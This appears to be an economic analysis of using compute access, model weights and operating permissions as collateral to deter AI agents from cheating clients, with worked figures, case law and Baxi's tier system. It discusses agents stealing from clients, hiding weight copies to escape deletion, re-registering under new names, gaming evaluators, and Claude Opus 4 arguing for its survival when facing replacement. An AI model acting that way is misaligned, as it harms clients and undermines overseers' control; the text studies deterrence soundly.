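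A harsher lockout reduces default in this model, but it can leave households worse off overall because it also cuts off power to people who have no money. The median secured household in the experiment went without power on 50 of the first 200 days. An honest agent that an evaluator wrongly finds guilty similarly loses days of access, which the provider can't give back by restoring its account.

Gertler, Green and colleagues (2025), in *The Welfare Benefits of Pay-As-You-Go Financing*, used a pricing experiment on smartphone loans to estimate how different contracts affect borrowers. For all but the riskiest customers, loans enforced by temporary remote lockout outperform traditional secured loans, which allow permanent seizure, under assumptions the researchers consider reasonable.

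Fenix's borrowers could end a lockout at any time by making another payment. Similarly, a client could have the provider keep an agent's account closed until the agent repays what it took. This would give the client a way to recover its money without anyone holding a deposit. The agreement also needs a minimum suspension, because an agent that only had to repay would still profit from cheating on average. If each day without the service costs the agent $100, a nine-day suspension plus repayment is just enough to deter it.

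*Screening with Cash Deposits in Digital Credit Markets* (Gertler, Green and Wolfram, 2026) reports a later trial that used cash. A digital lender asked some applicants for a temporary deposit before it paid out the loan. The lender refunded the deposit in full, so borrowers had no extra reason to repay, which makes the trial a poor comparison with the solar experiment. Fewer people took the loan, but repayment and profit rose substantially. Riskier borrowers were less likely to agree to pay the deposit, and among borrowers with the same measured risk, those who agreed repaid more reliably.

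So cash can improve a lender's results without deterring anyone, though a deposit that the borrower would lose on default would also add an incentive to repay. This makes field data on agents harder to interpret, because if a marketplace introduces access stakes and cheating falls, the cheats may have gone elsewhere. An experiment could check this with its own surprise group, in which agents agree to a stake and then learn, before they start work, that they can't lose it.

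It is less clear that a refundable deposit would screen AI agents as well as it screened borrowers. A household that can spare some cash is more likely to be able to repay a loan, but an operator's ability to spare $1,000 is weak evidence about whether its agent will misreport an exchange rate.

### What a suspension costs the agent

Let T be the length of the suspension in days, v the daily value of the service to the agent after paying for it, and s the daily value of the next-best substitute after paying for that. If moving to the substitute costs K, the agent loses

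L = T × (v − s) + K

An agent won't switch if the suspension is too short to justify the cost, so its loss is never more than T × v. Only days on which the agent would have used the service count towards T. If its last job ends on Friday, it loses nothing from a suspension that starts on Saturday.

An agent that earns $100 a day, after costs, by using a particular model would lose $1,200 from a 12-day suspension if the model has only one provider and no substitute. If the chance of forfeiture is one in four, the expected loss is $300, which is just enough to deter the agent from taking $300.

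Now suppose there are three providers. The agent would earn $90 a day with the best rival model, and rewriting its prompts and retesting its work would cost $150. The same 12-day suspension would then cost it 12 × $10 + $150, or $270. The client would need a 105-day suspension to bring the loss back to $1,200.

All three providers could agree to suspend the agent together. The suspension would then cost the agent the full $1,200 if it had no other model to use. But it could run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. As Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so they can't suspend an agent that uses it. If the agent could earn $80 a day with such a model after spending $200 to set it up, a joint suspension would cost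 it only $440.

| Situation | Earnings from best substitute | Switching cost | Loss from 12 days | Largest gain deterred | Days needed for a $1,200 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One provider, no substitute | None | None | $1,200 | $300 | 12 |
| Three providers, one suspends | $90 a day | $150 | $270 | $67.50 | 105 |
| Three providers, all suspend, no open-weight model | None | None | $1,200 | $300 | 12 |
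| All providers suspend, open-weight model available | $80 a day | $200 | $440 | $110 | 50 |

An open-weight model therefore limits the loss that any group of providers can threaten, and the limit falls as the model improves. If the agent could earn $95 a day with the open-weight model, a 12-day joint suspension would cost it $260, mostly for setting up the model. The agent would still need chips to run the model, so a client could also ask for a stake of compute, but that brings back the problems of pricing and holding compute.

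In the three-provider case, a suspension costs the agent $100 a day for the first 40 hours, because switching providers for so short a time would cost more than it saved. Each further day adds only $10. Lengthening a suspension therefore increases the loss slowly when the agent has a good substitute.

An agent that already has a second provider ready doesn't pay the $150 either. It loses $120 from the 12-day suspension, which deters it only from taking $30 or less. A client should therefore ask what fallback the agent has before setting the length of the suspension.

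Past outages are a better guide than the agent's bill to what access is worth. An agent that moved its work to another model within an hour of the last outage would probably do so again if its access were suspended. The bill shows only that the agent expects to gain something from the service, however little, because an agent that spends $40 a day on calls to the model stops spending that money during a suspension.

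For an agent whose goal isn't money, v and s measure progress towards the goal. Under the formula, services that only one party can supply then make better collateral. An agent that forecasts storms could lose its language model with little trouble but be helpless without a weather service's live sensor readings. Even a short suspension of those readings might deter it more than a large fine. The data has to be fresh, because an agent can download an archive before it cheats.

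### Accounts under new names

An agent that loses one account may be able to open another. In the example with one provider, suppose the agent can register under a new name for $20 and get equal access after a day. A suspension then costs it $120, however long the provider makes it. A cash bond doesn't have this weakness, because the agent can't recover a forfeited $1,200 by changing its name.

If new identities are easy to obtain, reputation also becomes a weaker stake. *Tempting the Agent* works out when a further stake is needed. In its model, an agent's business grows with its average rating and the depth of its record.

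In the paper's baseline, the agent earns 6 cents per period on each dollar of business while it is honest, and can steal 70 cents once before it has to rebuild its reputation. If a dollar next period is worth 90 cents now, earning 6 cents every period forever is worth 60 cents today. When reputation changes very slowly, each extra dollar of business therefore adds 10 cents more to the value of theft than to the value of honesty, so a better reputation makes this agent more tempted to steal even though it has more to lose.

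A stake can reverse this, but it must be larger if it is costly to post. If posting is free, a stake worth 10 cents per dollar of business closes the gap. If the agent has to deposit the stake and forgoes 3% of its value each period, the stake must be about 14 cents, because the deposit also makes honesty less profitable. At 5%, it must be 20 cents. Access that the agent can keep using while it is pledged is close to the free case. A costly deposit can also lead honest agents to put less effort into their work, according to the paper, which shouldn't happen when posting is free.

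These figures assume that an agent that steals always loses its stake. This may not hold for an access stake, because the evaluator may miss the theft or the agent may replace the account. The low cost of posting an access stake is an advantage over cash only if the provider can recognise an agent that returns after cheating.

Platforms can tie accounts to things that are harder to replace than an email address, such as a verified payment method or business credentials. They can also make new accounts less useful. If a new account supports only half as much work for its first month, the agent in the one-provider example loses $100 on the first day, $550 over the next 11 days and $20 for registration. Its total loss rises from $120 to $670, which is still not enough to deter a $300 theft.

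*Tempting the Agent* also finds that theft is generally worthwhile in fewer situations when cheats have to start again as newcomers than when they keep their old identity, including a long record with a damaged rating. This complicates the case for reversible suspension, because a provider that restores a guilty agent's account with its full history and usage limits returns most of what made the account valuable. It would do better to restore everything after a successful appeal, but to readmit guilty agents on the same terms as newcomers.

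### Providers outside the agreement

Fenix sold the solar system, made the loan and controlled the switch. Gertler and colleagues describe other lenders with similar control. The Mexican telephone company TELMEX lends customers money for computers and uses their internet access as collateral. American car lenders have used devices that stop a borrower's engine from starting, and more than two million vehicles have had one installed.

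A client that hires an AI agent usually doesn't run the model the agent depends on. The agent can promise to give up its account, but the client can't enforce the promise unless the provider has agreed to help. The provider also has a reason to refuse, because it loses sales while the agent is suspended. If an agent that spends $40 a day with the provider steals $300 from a client, suspending it for 12 days costs the provider $480, more than the client lost.

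If the provider carries out only eight in ten of the suspensions the evaluator orders, the loss needed to deter the $300 theft rises from $1,200 to $1,500. The client could pay the provider a small fee on every job in return for a binding promise to suspend. Since most jobs would end without a suspension, the fee could be much less than $480. A provider might abuse the power to suspend, but that is a separate problem.

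A reseller could take the provider's place by holding the main account, issuing the agent a key and canceling the key after a finding of misconduct. But this works only if the agent can't buy the same service directly. Otherwise, the agent can replace the lost access by registering with the provider, and it loses little more than the time that takes.

### Access that disappears anyway

An agent can also lose access without doing anything wrong. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order didn't explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but disagreed that this justified a recall.

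The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. ABC News's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that the company had released Fable widely only that week. The government allowed a limited return of Mythos on 26 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day.

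If an agent had pledged its access to Fable 5 and cheated on 13 June, a 12-day suspension would not have deprived it of anything, because the model was unavailable to everyone until 1 July. The client could avoid this by counting only days when other customers can use the service. The suspension would then have started on 1 July. But an agent deciding whether to cheat in mid-June couldn't have known that the model would return, and might have treated the access it had pledged as already lost.

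Anthropic's other models kept working throughout. An agent that had pledged its whole account would still have had access to lose, so a client should generally prefer that the agent pledge its account rather than one model. If everything the agent pledged becomes unavailable, the agreement could require the agent to post cash or stop work until access returns.

The risk that a service will be withdrawn weakens this stake, as the risk of a provider's failure does for frozen credits. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the service will be unavailable during the suspension anyway, a suspension that would otherwise need to cost the agent $1,200 has to cost about $1,333. The pledge adds no risk for an honest agent, which would have lost its access anyway. This is an advantage over frozen compute credits, which the agent might have spent before the provider failed if it hadn't pledged them.

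A client would struggle to estimate the chance of a withdrawal for models like these. The June order was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, so there are no earlier cases to base an estimate on. The government has since set up a system for vetting new models, which the Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes as licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that the government hasn't published the vetting framework, so it is unclear which models it covers.

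A withdrawal also changes the value of access to the models that remain. In the three-provider example, suppose the rival that would earn the agent $90 a day is no longer available, and the next best would earn it $80. If switching still costs $150, the agent's loss from a 12-day suspension rises from $270 to $390, even though neither the agent nor its own provider has changed anything.

In the longer run, though, withdrawing access probably makes it weaker collateral. A technology industry source told Axios in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that customers abroad would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could switch it off. A business with that worry has good reason to keep a second model ready, perhaps an open-weight one. That backup protects its work from another withdrawal, but its agent would also lose much less if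 it were suspended for cheating.

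## Model weights as collateral

An agent loses its credits or its account when the provider cancels them. But an agent that gives a client its model weights as security can keep a copy, and then it loses nothing if the client never returns the file.

Forfeiting weights therefore has to mean more than handing over a file. It could mean deleting every copy, giving the client a working copy so that the agent loses exclusive control, or publishing the weights for anyone to download. How much the agent loses in each case depends on its goals.

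| The agent cares about | Deletion | The client gets a copy | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own continuation | It may lose everything it values | It loses little, since the weights survive | It probably gains, since many more copies exist |
| Its task | It loses the time and quality that switching models costs | It loses little, unless the client opposes the task | It loses little, unless someone uses the weights against the task |
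| Its competitive position | It loses income until it can replace the weights | It loses its advantage over the client | It loses its advantage over everyone |

Publishing the weights as a penalty would reward an agent that wants them to survive. It would also spread a model that an evaluator had just caught cheating, and a successful appeal couldn't reverse the release. Deleting the weights threatens such an agent only if nobody has kept a copy.

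### Whose weights are they?

Most agents run on weights that neither they nor their operators could pledge. An agent that calls a commercial model over the internet uses weights that belong to the developer and serve many other customers. An operator that runs an open-weight model holds a copy of the weights, but it can download another after forfeiting that one.

An operator can create private weights by training a model from scratch or by fine-tuning a public model on its own data. The operator normally owns these weights, so pledging them deters the operator more directly than the agent. If an AI agent did the training, it may be unclear who owns the result. The law firm Miller Thomson notes that under many current Canadian laws, an AI may be unable to own intellectual property, and the person using it may not own what it produces either.

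### Keys, sealed hardware and proof of deletion

Encrypted weights are useless without the decryption key. Under key escrow, the operator keeps the encrypted file and a third party holds the only key. After a finding of misconduct, the third party can destroy the key, give it to the client or publish it with the file, and so could carry out any of the penalties in the table.

Encryption is a mature technology, and RAND lists encrypting weights and restricting access to them among its security controls for AI models. Both sides have to trust the third party not to leak or lose the key, and losing it would destroy an honest agent's weights. Splitting the key among several holders reduces both risks. Suppose five holders each have a share, any three shares can rebuild the key, and each holder has an independent 2% chance of losing its share. The chance of losing the key is then about 0.008%,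 compared with 2% for a single holder, and a thief would need shares from three holders.

With key escrow alone, the weights are a deposited stake, because the agent can't run the model while a third party holds the key. If the third party lends out the key for use on ordinary servers, the operator can decrypt the weights and save a copy.

Sealed hardware could let the agent keep using the weights while they are pledged. The third party first checks an attestation, a signed report from the hardware about the software it is running, and then releases the key. The hardware loads the encrypted file, decrypts it internally and runs the model, but gives nobody a way to read the weights out. To enforce a forfeiture, the third party withholds the key the next time the hardware needs it. The client has to trust the chip maker, the software running on the hardware and whoever guards the building.

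Parts of this system already exist. Magdy (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Weights*, describes attestation and sealed computing as ways to protect frontier models from theft. Adoption seems patchy, though. Fortanix's *Companies Are Exposing Their Model Weights and Leaking Enterprise Value* warns that many companies encrypt a model on disk but leave its weights unprotected in memory while it runs. As a security vendor, Fortanix has an interest in stressing the problem.

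These products mainly protect an owner's weights from outsiders, but weights can serve as a stake only if the owner can't keep a copy. That is harder to ensure, because an operator that trained the model on ordinary servers may have saved the weights before they were sealed. To prevent this, the seal has to be in place before training starts, or a trusted third party has to do the training. Even then, the operator could train a substitute on the sealed model's answers.

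With proof of deletion, no one holds the weights as collateral during the job. Instead, the agent must prove that it has erased them after a finding of misconduct. One method is for the client to send enough random data to fill a device's memory and then ask for it back. A device that returns all of it has no room left for the weights. This can work for a small device with a known amount of memory, but it can't detect copies on other machines. The client would need a list of every place the weights could be, and there is no reliable way to get one for a company with cloud accounts and backups.

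An agent that plans to cheat has the most reason to hide a copy of its weights. Suppose deletion would cost an honest agent $600,000 and the evaluator wrongly penalises honest agents 5% of the time. An honest agent loses $30,000 on average, while a cheat with a hidden copy loses almost nothing. This collateral is worse than none because it penalises honest agents without deterring cheats.

### What happened when regulators ordered deletion

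In practice, regulators have relied on sworn statements. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has repeatedly ordered companies to delete models built from data they had allegedly obtained or used improperly. Kaminski's *AI Disgorgement or AI Recalls* (2025), a Jotwell review of two law articles, traces the practice to a 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica. These orders are the closest precedent for forfeiting weights, although none of the companies had pledged its models as collateral.

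The 2021 case concerned Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* covered any model the company had developed even partly from Ever users' facial images and other biometric data. Everalbum had 90 days to delete these models and confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC could also demand records within ten days, interview willing staff and pose as a customer or supplier. The order did not require technical proof of deletion, and it let the company keep anything the law required it to preserve, such as evidence for a lawsuit.

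The company, by then called Paravision, reported in 2022 that it had filed its sworn statements on time. It had closed the app in September 2020, months before the order took effect, and said it hadn't used Ever data to train the face-recognition technology it was selling. The order may therefore have cost it little revenue. The company also owed no damages, and would owe a civil penalty only if it broke the order, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty*.

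In 2022, WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo settled a case over a weight-loss app that collected children's data without parental permission. The FTC announced that they had to destroy any algorithms derived from the data and pay $1.5 million. Compliance was again to be checked through a sworn statement. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), a law firm's newsletter, quotes this requirement and a 90-day deadline.

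The Rite Aid case, which the FTC announced in December 2023, went further. The pharmacy chain had used face recognition to look for shoplifters, and the system wrongly flagged thousands of customers. The FTC's *Decision and Order* gave Rite Aid 45 days to delete the images and any models derived from them. Rite Aid also had to tell other companies that had received the material to delete it, and ask them for written confirmation.

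Rite Aid had bought its face-recognition technology from outside vendors, according to the FTC, so it probably had few models of its own to lose. The same order banned Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years. The ban probably hurt Rite Aid more than the deletion did, since it took away something the company had been using. Christina Lee, in one of the articles Kaminski reviews, argues that deletion often has little effect on the wrongdoer and may hurt innocent companies elsewhere in the supply chain.

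South Korea's privacy regulator, the PIPC, also divided the loss unevenly. Kakao Pay, a payment company, had given Alipay data on about 40 million users to help build a model that scored Apple customers' ability to pay. In January 2025, the PIPC (2025) fined Kakao Pay about $4.2 million and Apple about $1.7 million, and ordered Alipay to destroy the model. Kakao Pay challenged its sanctions in court and lost in June 2026, Edaily reported.

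The FTC now seems less keen on deletion. According to Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, commissioner Mark Meador said in March 2026 that people see deletion as one of "the more extreme measures". The same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014. The settlement required neither payment nor deletion.

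Clarifai nevertheless certified to the FTC in April that it had deleted 3 million photos and the face-recognition models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). OkCupid paid nothing for breaking its privacy policy, while Clarifai gave up models that may not have been worth much after nearly 12 years.

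Deletion is also hard to scale to the offence. Daniel Wilf-Townsend, whose article Kaminski also reviews, criticises the FTC's approach as a "no bad bytes" rule, because a small amount of unlawful data can lead to the deletion of a whole model. Staking weights raises a similar problem. A client can take 250 of an agent's 1,000 GPU-hours, but deleting a quarter of a model's weights would probably ruin the whole model. An evaluator may hesitate to destroy a valuable model over a $300 theft, and the stake deters an agent less if the agent expects this hesitation.

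### What the weights are worth

Suppose an operator spent $4 million training a private model. Licences bring in $150,000 a month after running costs, and the operator expects to earn another $1.8 million from them over the next year. If the operator lost the weights, it could fine-tune a newer open-weight model to do the same work for $300,000, but would earn nothing for two months. Deletion would therefore cost it $600,000, including $300,000 in lost income.

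With a one-in-four chance of forfeiture, this stake deters cheating for gains of up to $150,000. A client that valued the weights at their $4 million training cost would wrongly expect the stake to deter gains of up to $1 million. The operator has already spent that $4 million and wouldn't need to spend it again to get an equivalent model.

Retraining the original model may also cost less than the first training run, because an operator that keeps its data, code and notes can skip the experiments that failed. After the Everalbum settlement, the Washington Legal Foundation (2021) asked whether deletion destroys a company's intellectual property rights or only their implementation. How much an operator loses when staked weights are deleted depends on how much of the know-how survives.

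Publication can cost the operator more than deletion. If rivals start offering the published model cheaply and the operator's income drops to $30,000 a month, it loses $1.44 million over the year. To recover its advantage, the operator would need to train a better model rather than an equivalent one, because its rivals already have the published model.

Now suppose another developer releases an open-weight model that does the same work equally well, and the operator's income drops to $30,000 a month. If the new model takes two weeks and $20,000 to set up, deleting the old weights would cost the operator only $35,000, including lost income. Publishing them would cost it nothing, because anyone can download an equally good model. Cheaper computing gradually reduces the value of a compute credit, but a single release can remove most of a private model's value at once. A client that accepts weights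 should be able to demand cash as soon as this happens.

Lenders already accept AI chips as collateral. Fluidstack, a British startup, has borrowed more than $10 billion against its Nvidia chips, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA AI GPUs used as collateral for loans*. But lenders have asked for higher interest because chips lose value quickly. A lender can repossess a chip and rent it to someone else, and the borrower can't secretly keep a copy.

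A brief search found no loan secured specifically on model weights. This is weak evidence that weights aren't used as collateral, because a loan secured on all of a company's intellectual property might include them. Miller Thomson warns that a lender with a valid claim to AI-related property may be unable to use it without the access credentials and keys. *Intellectual Property Collateral and the Governance of Innovation Finance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) notes that liquidating a struggling firm too early may destroy valuable knowledge. Deleting the weights would also destroy valuable knowledge, and it would raise no money to repay the lender.

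### Promises to keep old models

Some developers may be unwilling to delete weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly in-house for at least as long as the company exists. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* documentation page still stated the commitment in August 2026.

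The promise rules out deletion as a penalty for an agent that runs on one of these models. It presumably doesn't cover other companies' private weights, and a regulator's deletion order would probably override it.

One of Anthropic's reasons for the promise is also an argument against threatening deletion. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario left it no other option, it showed what Anthropic calls concerning misaligned behaviours. Threatening such a model with deletion might influence it, but could also provoke the misconduct that the stake is meant to prevent.

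Some models may not care about saving their weights. Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement when Anthropic interviewed it beforehand. Interviews are weak evidence, since Zhou and Ackerman found in an essay-writing competition that models' stated preferences didn't affect how hard they worked. Still, a client can't assume that every model would behave well to save its weights.

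A model might also care about being run, not only about having its weights stored. Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026). Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again. It could make a model's return conditional on good behaviour, which would give the model something to lose even if its weights were never deleted. But this would bring back some of the pressure that the promise to preserve weights is supposed to relieve.

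For private weights in sealed hardware, a temporary suspension is usually a better penalty than deletion. The operator in the example initially earned $5,000 a day from its model, so withholding the key for about six hours would cost it roughly the $1,200 needed to deter a $300 theft. Like an account suspension, this penalty is reversible and can last longer for a worse offence, but the operator loses less if it has another model ready.

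## Operating permissions as collateral

An agent that loses its permission to trade with clients' money can no longer steal through those trades. Because the permission covers the actions the agent abused, revoking it can protect clients even if the threat of losing it didn't deter the agent. Compute, model access and weights, by contrast, are useful for almost anything, and an agent that loses one of them may find a substitute and keep cheating.

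Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, calls this second effect incapacitation, which means preventing harm by barring someone from an activity. His examples are revoking a dangerous driver's licence and closing a restaurant that might serve spoiled food. Unlike deterrence, incapacitation doesn't require the offender to know about the sanction, take it into account or have something to lose.

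### What remains if the agent doesn't care

Suppose the currency agent does one job a day for 20 days and takes $300 from every client. The evaluator has a one in four chance of catching each theft. The agent cares only about its current task, so losing its permission would not set back its goals, and no suspension will deter it.

If nobody revokes the permission, the agent takes $6,000. If the trading platform revokes it as soon as the evaluator first catches a theft, the expected number of thefts is

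(1 − 0.75^20) / 0.25 ≈ 4

The agent then takes about $1,200 on average, so revocation saves clients the other $4,800 even if it doesn't deter the agent. Perfect deterrence could save only $1,200 more.

Incapacitation prevents much less loss when detection is poor. If the evaluator catches one theft in 20, the agent gets away with about 13 thefts on average, and revocation saves only about $2,150. Revocation saves nothing if the agent plans a single large theft on the last day. It also works only if somebody enforces the ban. A driving ban doesn't physically stop someone from starting a car, but a trading platform can block a banned agent by checking its permission before every order.

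The two effects call for suspensions of different lengths. A suspension meant to deter has to be longer when detection is less likely. For incapacitation, Shavell's rule is to keep the offender out for as long as the harm it would probably do exceeds the cost of excluding it, however likely it was to get caught. If the operator fixes the agent's fault on the second day of a 12-day suspension, the agent no longer needs to be incapacitated, but it should still serve the other ten days to deter other agents, which would otherwise expect shorter suspensions.

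Incapacitation doesn't require an offence. Shavell notes that past misconduct is relevant to it only as evidence of future danger, so a failed safety test could justify withdrawing a permission from an agent that has never cheated. Withdrawing it is a sensible precaution, but it shouldn't count as forfeiture, since the agent hasn't broken any agreement.

### How Baxi's tiers work

Baxi's market for AI agents, where the proposal for compute bonds comes from, is mainly a system of graded permissions. It works in four steps.

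1. **Tests set a tier.** Three sets of tests measure whether an agent keeps to its constraints when instructions are compressed, whether it accepts fabricated claims, and how it handles ethical dilemmas under pressure. The agent's lowest result determines its tier, so it can't make up for gullibility by being good at following instructions.
2. **The tier sets a budget ceiling.** The lowest level of activity is pre-approved microtasks. Above it come contracts with verified objectives, independent dealing with other parties, hiring sub-agents and, at the top, self-modification. Each tier also caps the total penalties on the contracts an agent holds at one time.
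3. **Certification decays.** The system multiplies each test score by e^(−λt), where t is the time since certification and λ is the rate of decay. An agent that doesn't retake the tests eventually drops to the bottom.
4. **Random audits can demote.** An agent that does badly in a spot check falls at once to the tier its new scores justify. Agents in higher tiers face more frequent checks.

Baxi leaves the thresholds and ceilings open. Suppose they are as follows, and an agent earns more in a higher tier.

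| Tier | Lowest score needed | Budget ceiling | Agent's monthly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | $20,000 | $1,500 |
| 2 | 0.6 | $5,000 | $600 |
| 1 | 0.4 | $1,000 | $150 |

An agent with scores of 0.95, 0.91 and 0.88 starts in tier 3. If scores decay at 5% a month, its lowest score falls below 0.8 after about two months, and it drops to tier 2 unless it takes the tests again. (Baxi describes this decay as slow at first and faster later, but an exponential loses most at the start.)

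Demotion can serve as a forfeiture whose size depends on how far the agent falls and for how long. Falling from tier 3 to tier 2 costs the agent $900 a month, or $30 a day. If the chance of forfeiture is one in four, deterring a $300 theft requires a penalty of $1,200, which is equivalent to a 40-day demotion. Falling two tiers costs $45 a day, so 27 days is enough. The agent keeps working during the demotion, on jobs where it can do less damage.

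The penalty is weaker at lower tiers. An agent in tier 2 loses only $15 a day by falling to tier 1, so the demotion would have to last 80 days to deter it as strongly. A low ceiling partly makes up for this if it also limits how much the agent can steal.

In Baxi's formal model, an agent that breaks a contract is penalized but not demoted. The audits measure how an agent does on tests, so one that does well on them would keep its tier even if it cheated its clients. For the tier to serve as collateral, the rules would have to demote an agent after a finding of misconduct.

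Baxi proves three theorems about the system, but none shows that it deters cheating. The first is that an agent's exposure, meaning the sum of the penalties written into its contracts, never exceeds the ceiling for its current tier. Those penalties may be far less than the harm the agent could do. The proof also depends on somebody enforcing the ceiling at every moment. If an agent with $15,000 of penalties outstanding drops to tier 2, someone has to cancel contracts carrying at least $10,000 of those penalties, and the clients lose their supplier partway through a job.

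According to the second theorem, agents profit more from becoming robust than from becoming more capable. The theorem assumes that there is demand for work in every tier, that higher tiers pay more and that fewer agents qualify for them. But the profit formula omits capability, so by construction a more capable agent earns nothing extra. The formula also omits the cost of becoming robust and any gain from cheating, which is G in the deterrence condition.

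The third theorem, that average safety never falls as the market grows, looks false as stated. Baxi measures safety as average robustness weighted by exposure. If the market has one agent with $10,000 of exposure and a robustness of 0.9, and a second joins with $1,000 of exposure and a robustness of 0.5, the average falls to 0.86. The proof shows that the new agent adds a positive amount to the numerator but does not account for what it adds to the denominator.

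The design also applies only to tasks whose constraints a machine can check, and Baxi hasn't yet tested it in a simulation or a pilot. Even so, the tiers are the most developed account of how an agent could lose part of its permission to act, and the idea doesn't depend on the theorems.

### When fines can't reach the offender

A fine transfers money, whereas a prison term uses up resources and the prisoner's time. Shavell concludes that a legal system should use non-monetary sanctions only where fines can't deter enough, and only after it has taken all the money it can. Non-monetary sanctions are more worthwhile when the offender has few assets, punishment is unlikely, the gain from the offence is large, or the harm is serious.

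Suspending an agent is much cheaper than running a prison, but it still wastes the agent's work. Suppose the currency agent earns $100 a day, and each day's work is worth $40 more to its clients than the next-best service. A 12-day suspension costs the agent the required $1,200 and costs its clients $480. If the agent also has $500 in cash and minds losing it, the evaluator can take the $500 and suspend the agent for seven days. The deterrent is the same, but the clients lose only $280.

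Miceli's *Deterrence and Incapacitation* (2009) models a fine that can be as large as necessary. Such a fine deters every crime that does more harm than good, so there is nothing left for prison to prevent. In this model, a fine fails only when the offender can't pay it.

A second reason may apply to AI agents, since a fine doesn't deter an agent that has no use for its money. If the currency agent were like this, it would still be worth taking its $500 first, because the money can compensate a client, but the suspension would have to last the full 12 days. This extends Shavell's argument to cases he didn't have in mind, and it holds only if the agent has a use for the permission.

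A later model shows when it is better to give up on deterrence. In Shavell (2014), *A Simple Model of Optimal Deterrence and Incapacitation*, people live for two periods and can commit one crime in each. In the main example, a crime benefits the offender by 10 and causes harm of 100, and each period in prison costs the prisoner 20 and the state 5. If the chance of getting caught is at least 50%, the threat of prison deters everyone. Between 20% and 50%, the threat deters only the young, who have two periods to lose. Below 20%, it deters nobody, but imprisoning young offenders is still worthwhile because two periods in prison cost 50 in total and prevent a second crime with a net harm of 90.

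Catching more offenders costs money, so the best policy can be to catch and imprison a few, even if this deters no one. The same could hold for AI agents when audits are expensive. Revoking permissions protects clients in proportion to the number of audits the evaluator can afford, whereas a deterrent too weak to outweigh the gain from cheating may achieve nothing.

Incapacitation can also strengthen deterrence, because a prisoner loses the gains from later crimes. In Shavell's example, this lowers the detection rate needed to deter young people from 25% to 20%. Likewise, an agent that hopes to cheat repeatedly has more to lose from having its permissions revoked than an honest agent with the same legitimate earnings.

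Locking up car thieves may achieve little if new thieves meet the same demand for stolen cars, an objection Shavell credits to the economist Isaac Ehrlich. An operator can replace a banned agent even more easily by starting an identical one. Baxi's registration records a digital fingerprint of each agent's weights and design, so a ban could cover every agent with the same fingerprint. Slightly retraining the model would change the fingerprint, but the new version would have to pass the tests before it could start work.

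### What driving licences show

Drivers already put a permission, their licence, at risk whenever they drive. Under a points system, each offence adds penalty points or deducts points from an initial balance, and a driver who reaches the limit loses the licence. Bourgeon and Picard (2007), in *Point-record driving licence and road safety*, argue that this deters most drivers from offending and takes the dangerous ones off the road. They study points as a complement to fines and consider immediate withdrawal of the licence for very serious offences.

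In *Incentive Mechanisms for Safe Driving* (2011), Pinquet, Dionne and colleagues tested whether the threat of losing a licence deterred offences among about 41,000 licence holders in Quebec. Points there expired after two years, and drivers lost their licence at 12 points, or 15 from 1990. Drivers with more points tend to be worse drivers, so if the threat had no effect, the rate of new offences should keep rising with points. Instead, it rose up to seven points and then fell. A driver with seven points who picked up two more became 19% less likely to offend again. Because the extra points also indicated a worse driver, the threat itself probably reduced offending by more than 19%.

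Some of the effect may come from the warning letter that Quebec's licensing agency sends drivers when they pass seven points. The fall in offences didn't clearly carry over to accidents, which kept rising until drivers had ten points. Pinquet and colleagues suggest that drivers close to losing their licence may pay more attention to radar without otherwise driving better. An agent close to losing its permission could similarly learn what the evaluator checks.

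The researchers also estimated the cost of points to drivers in Canadian dollars. A 1992 reform tied insurance premiums to points, which raised the expected cost of an offence by about $12 on top of an average fine of $130. Offences fell by 15%. From that response, they estimated that one more offence cost a driver with over seven points the equivalent of $120 to $195, beyond the fine, if the driver discounted the future at 3% a year. At 6%, the estimate fell to $41 to $56. They put the cost of losing the licence at $700 to $1,178 at the 3% rate, or roughly five to nine average fines.

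These values are rough because the reform had no control group and the calculation assumes that drivers near the limit respond to money as the average driver does. But the method would suit agents well. A marketplace could vary the fee or fine for a breach, see how much cheating changes, and use the result to put a price on the threat of suspension. This should be more reliable than asking an agent what its permission is worth.

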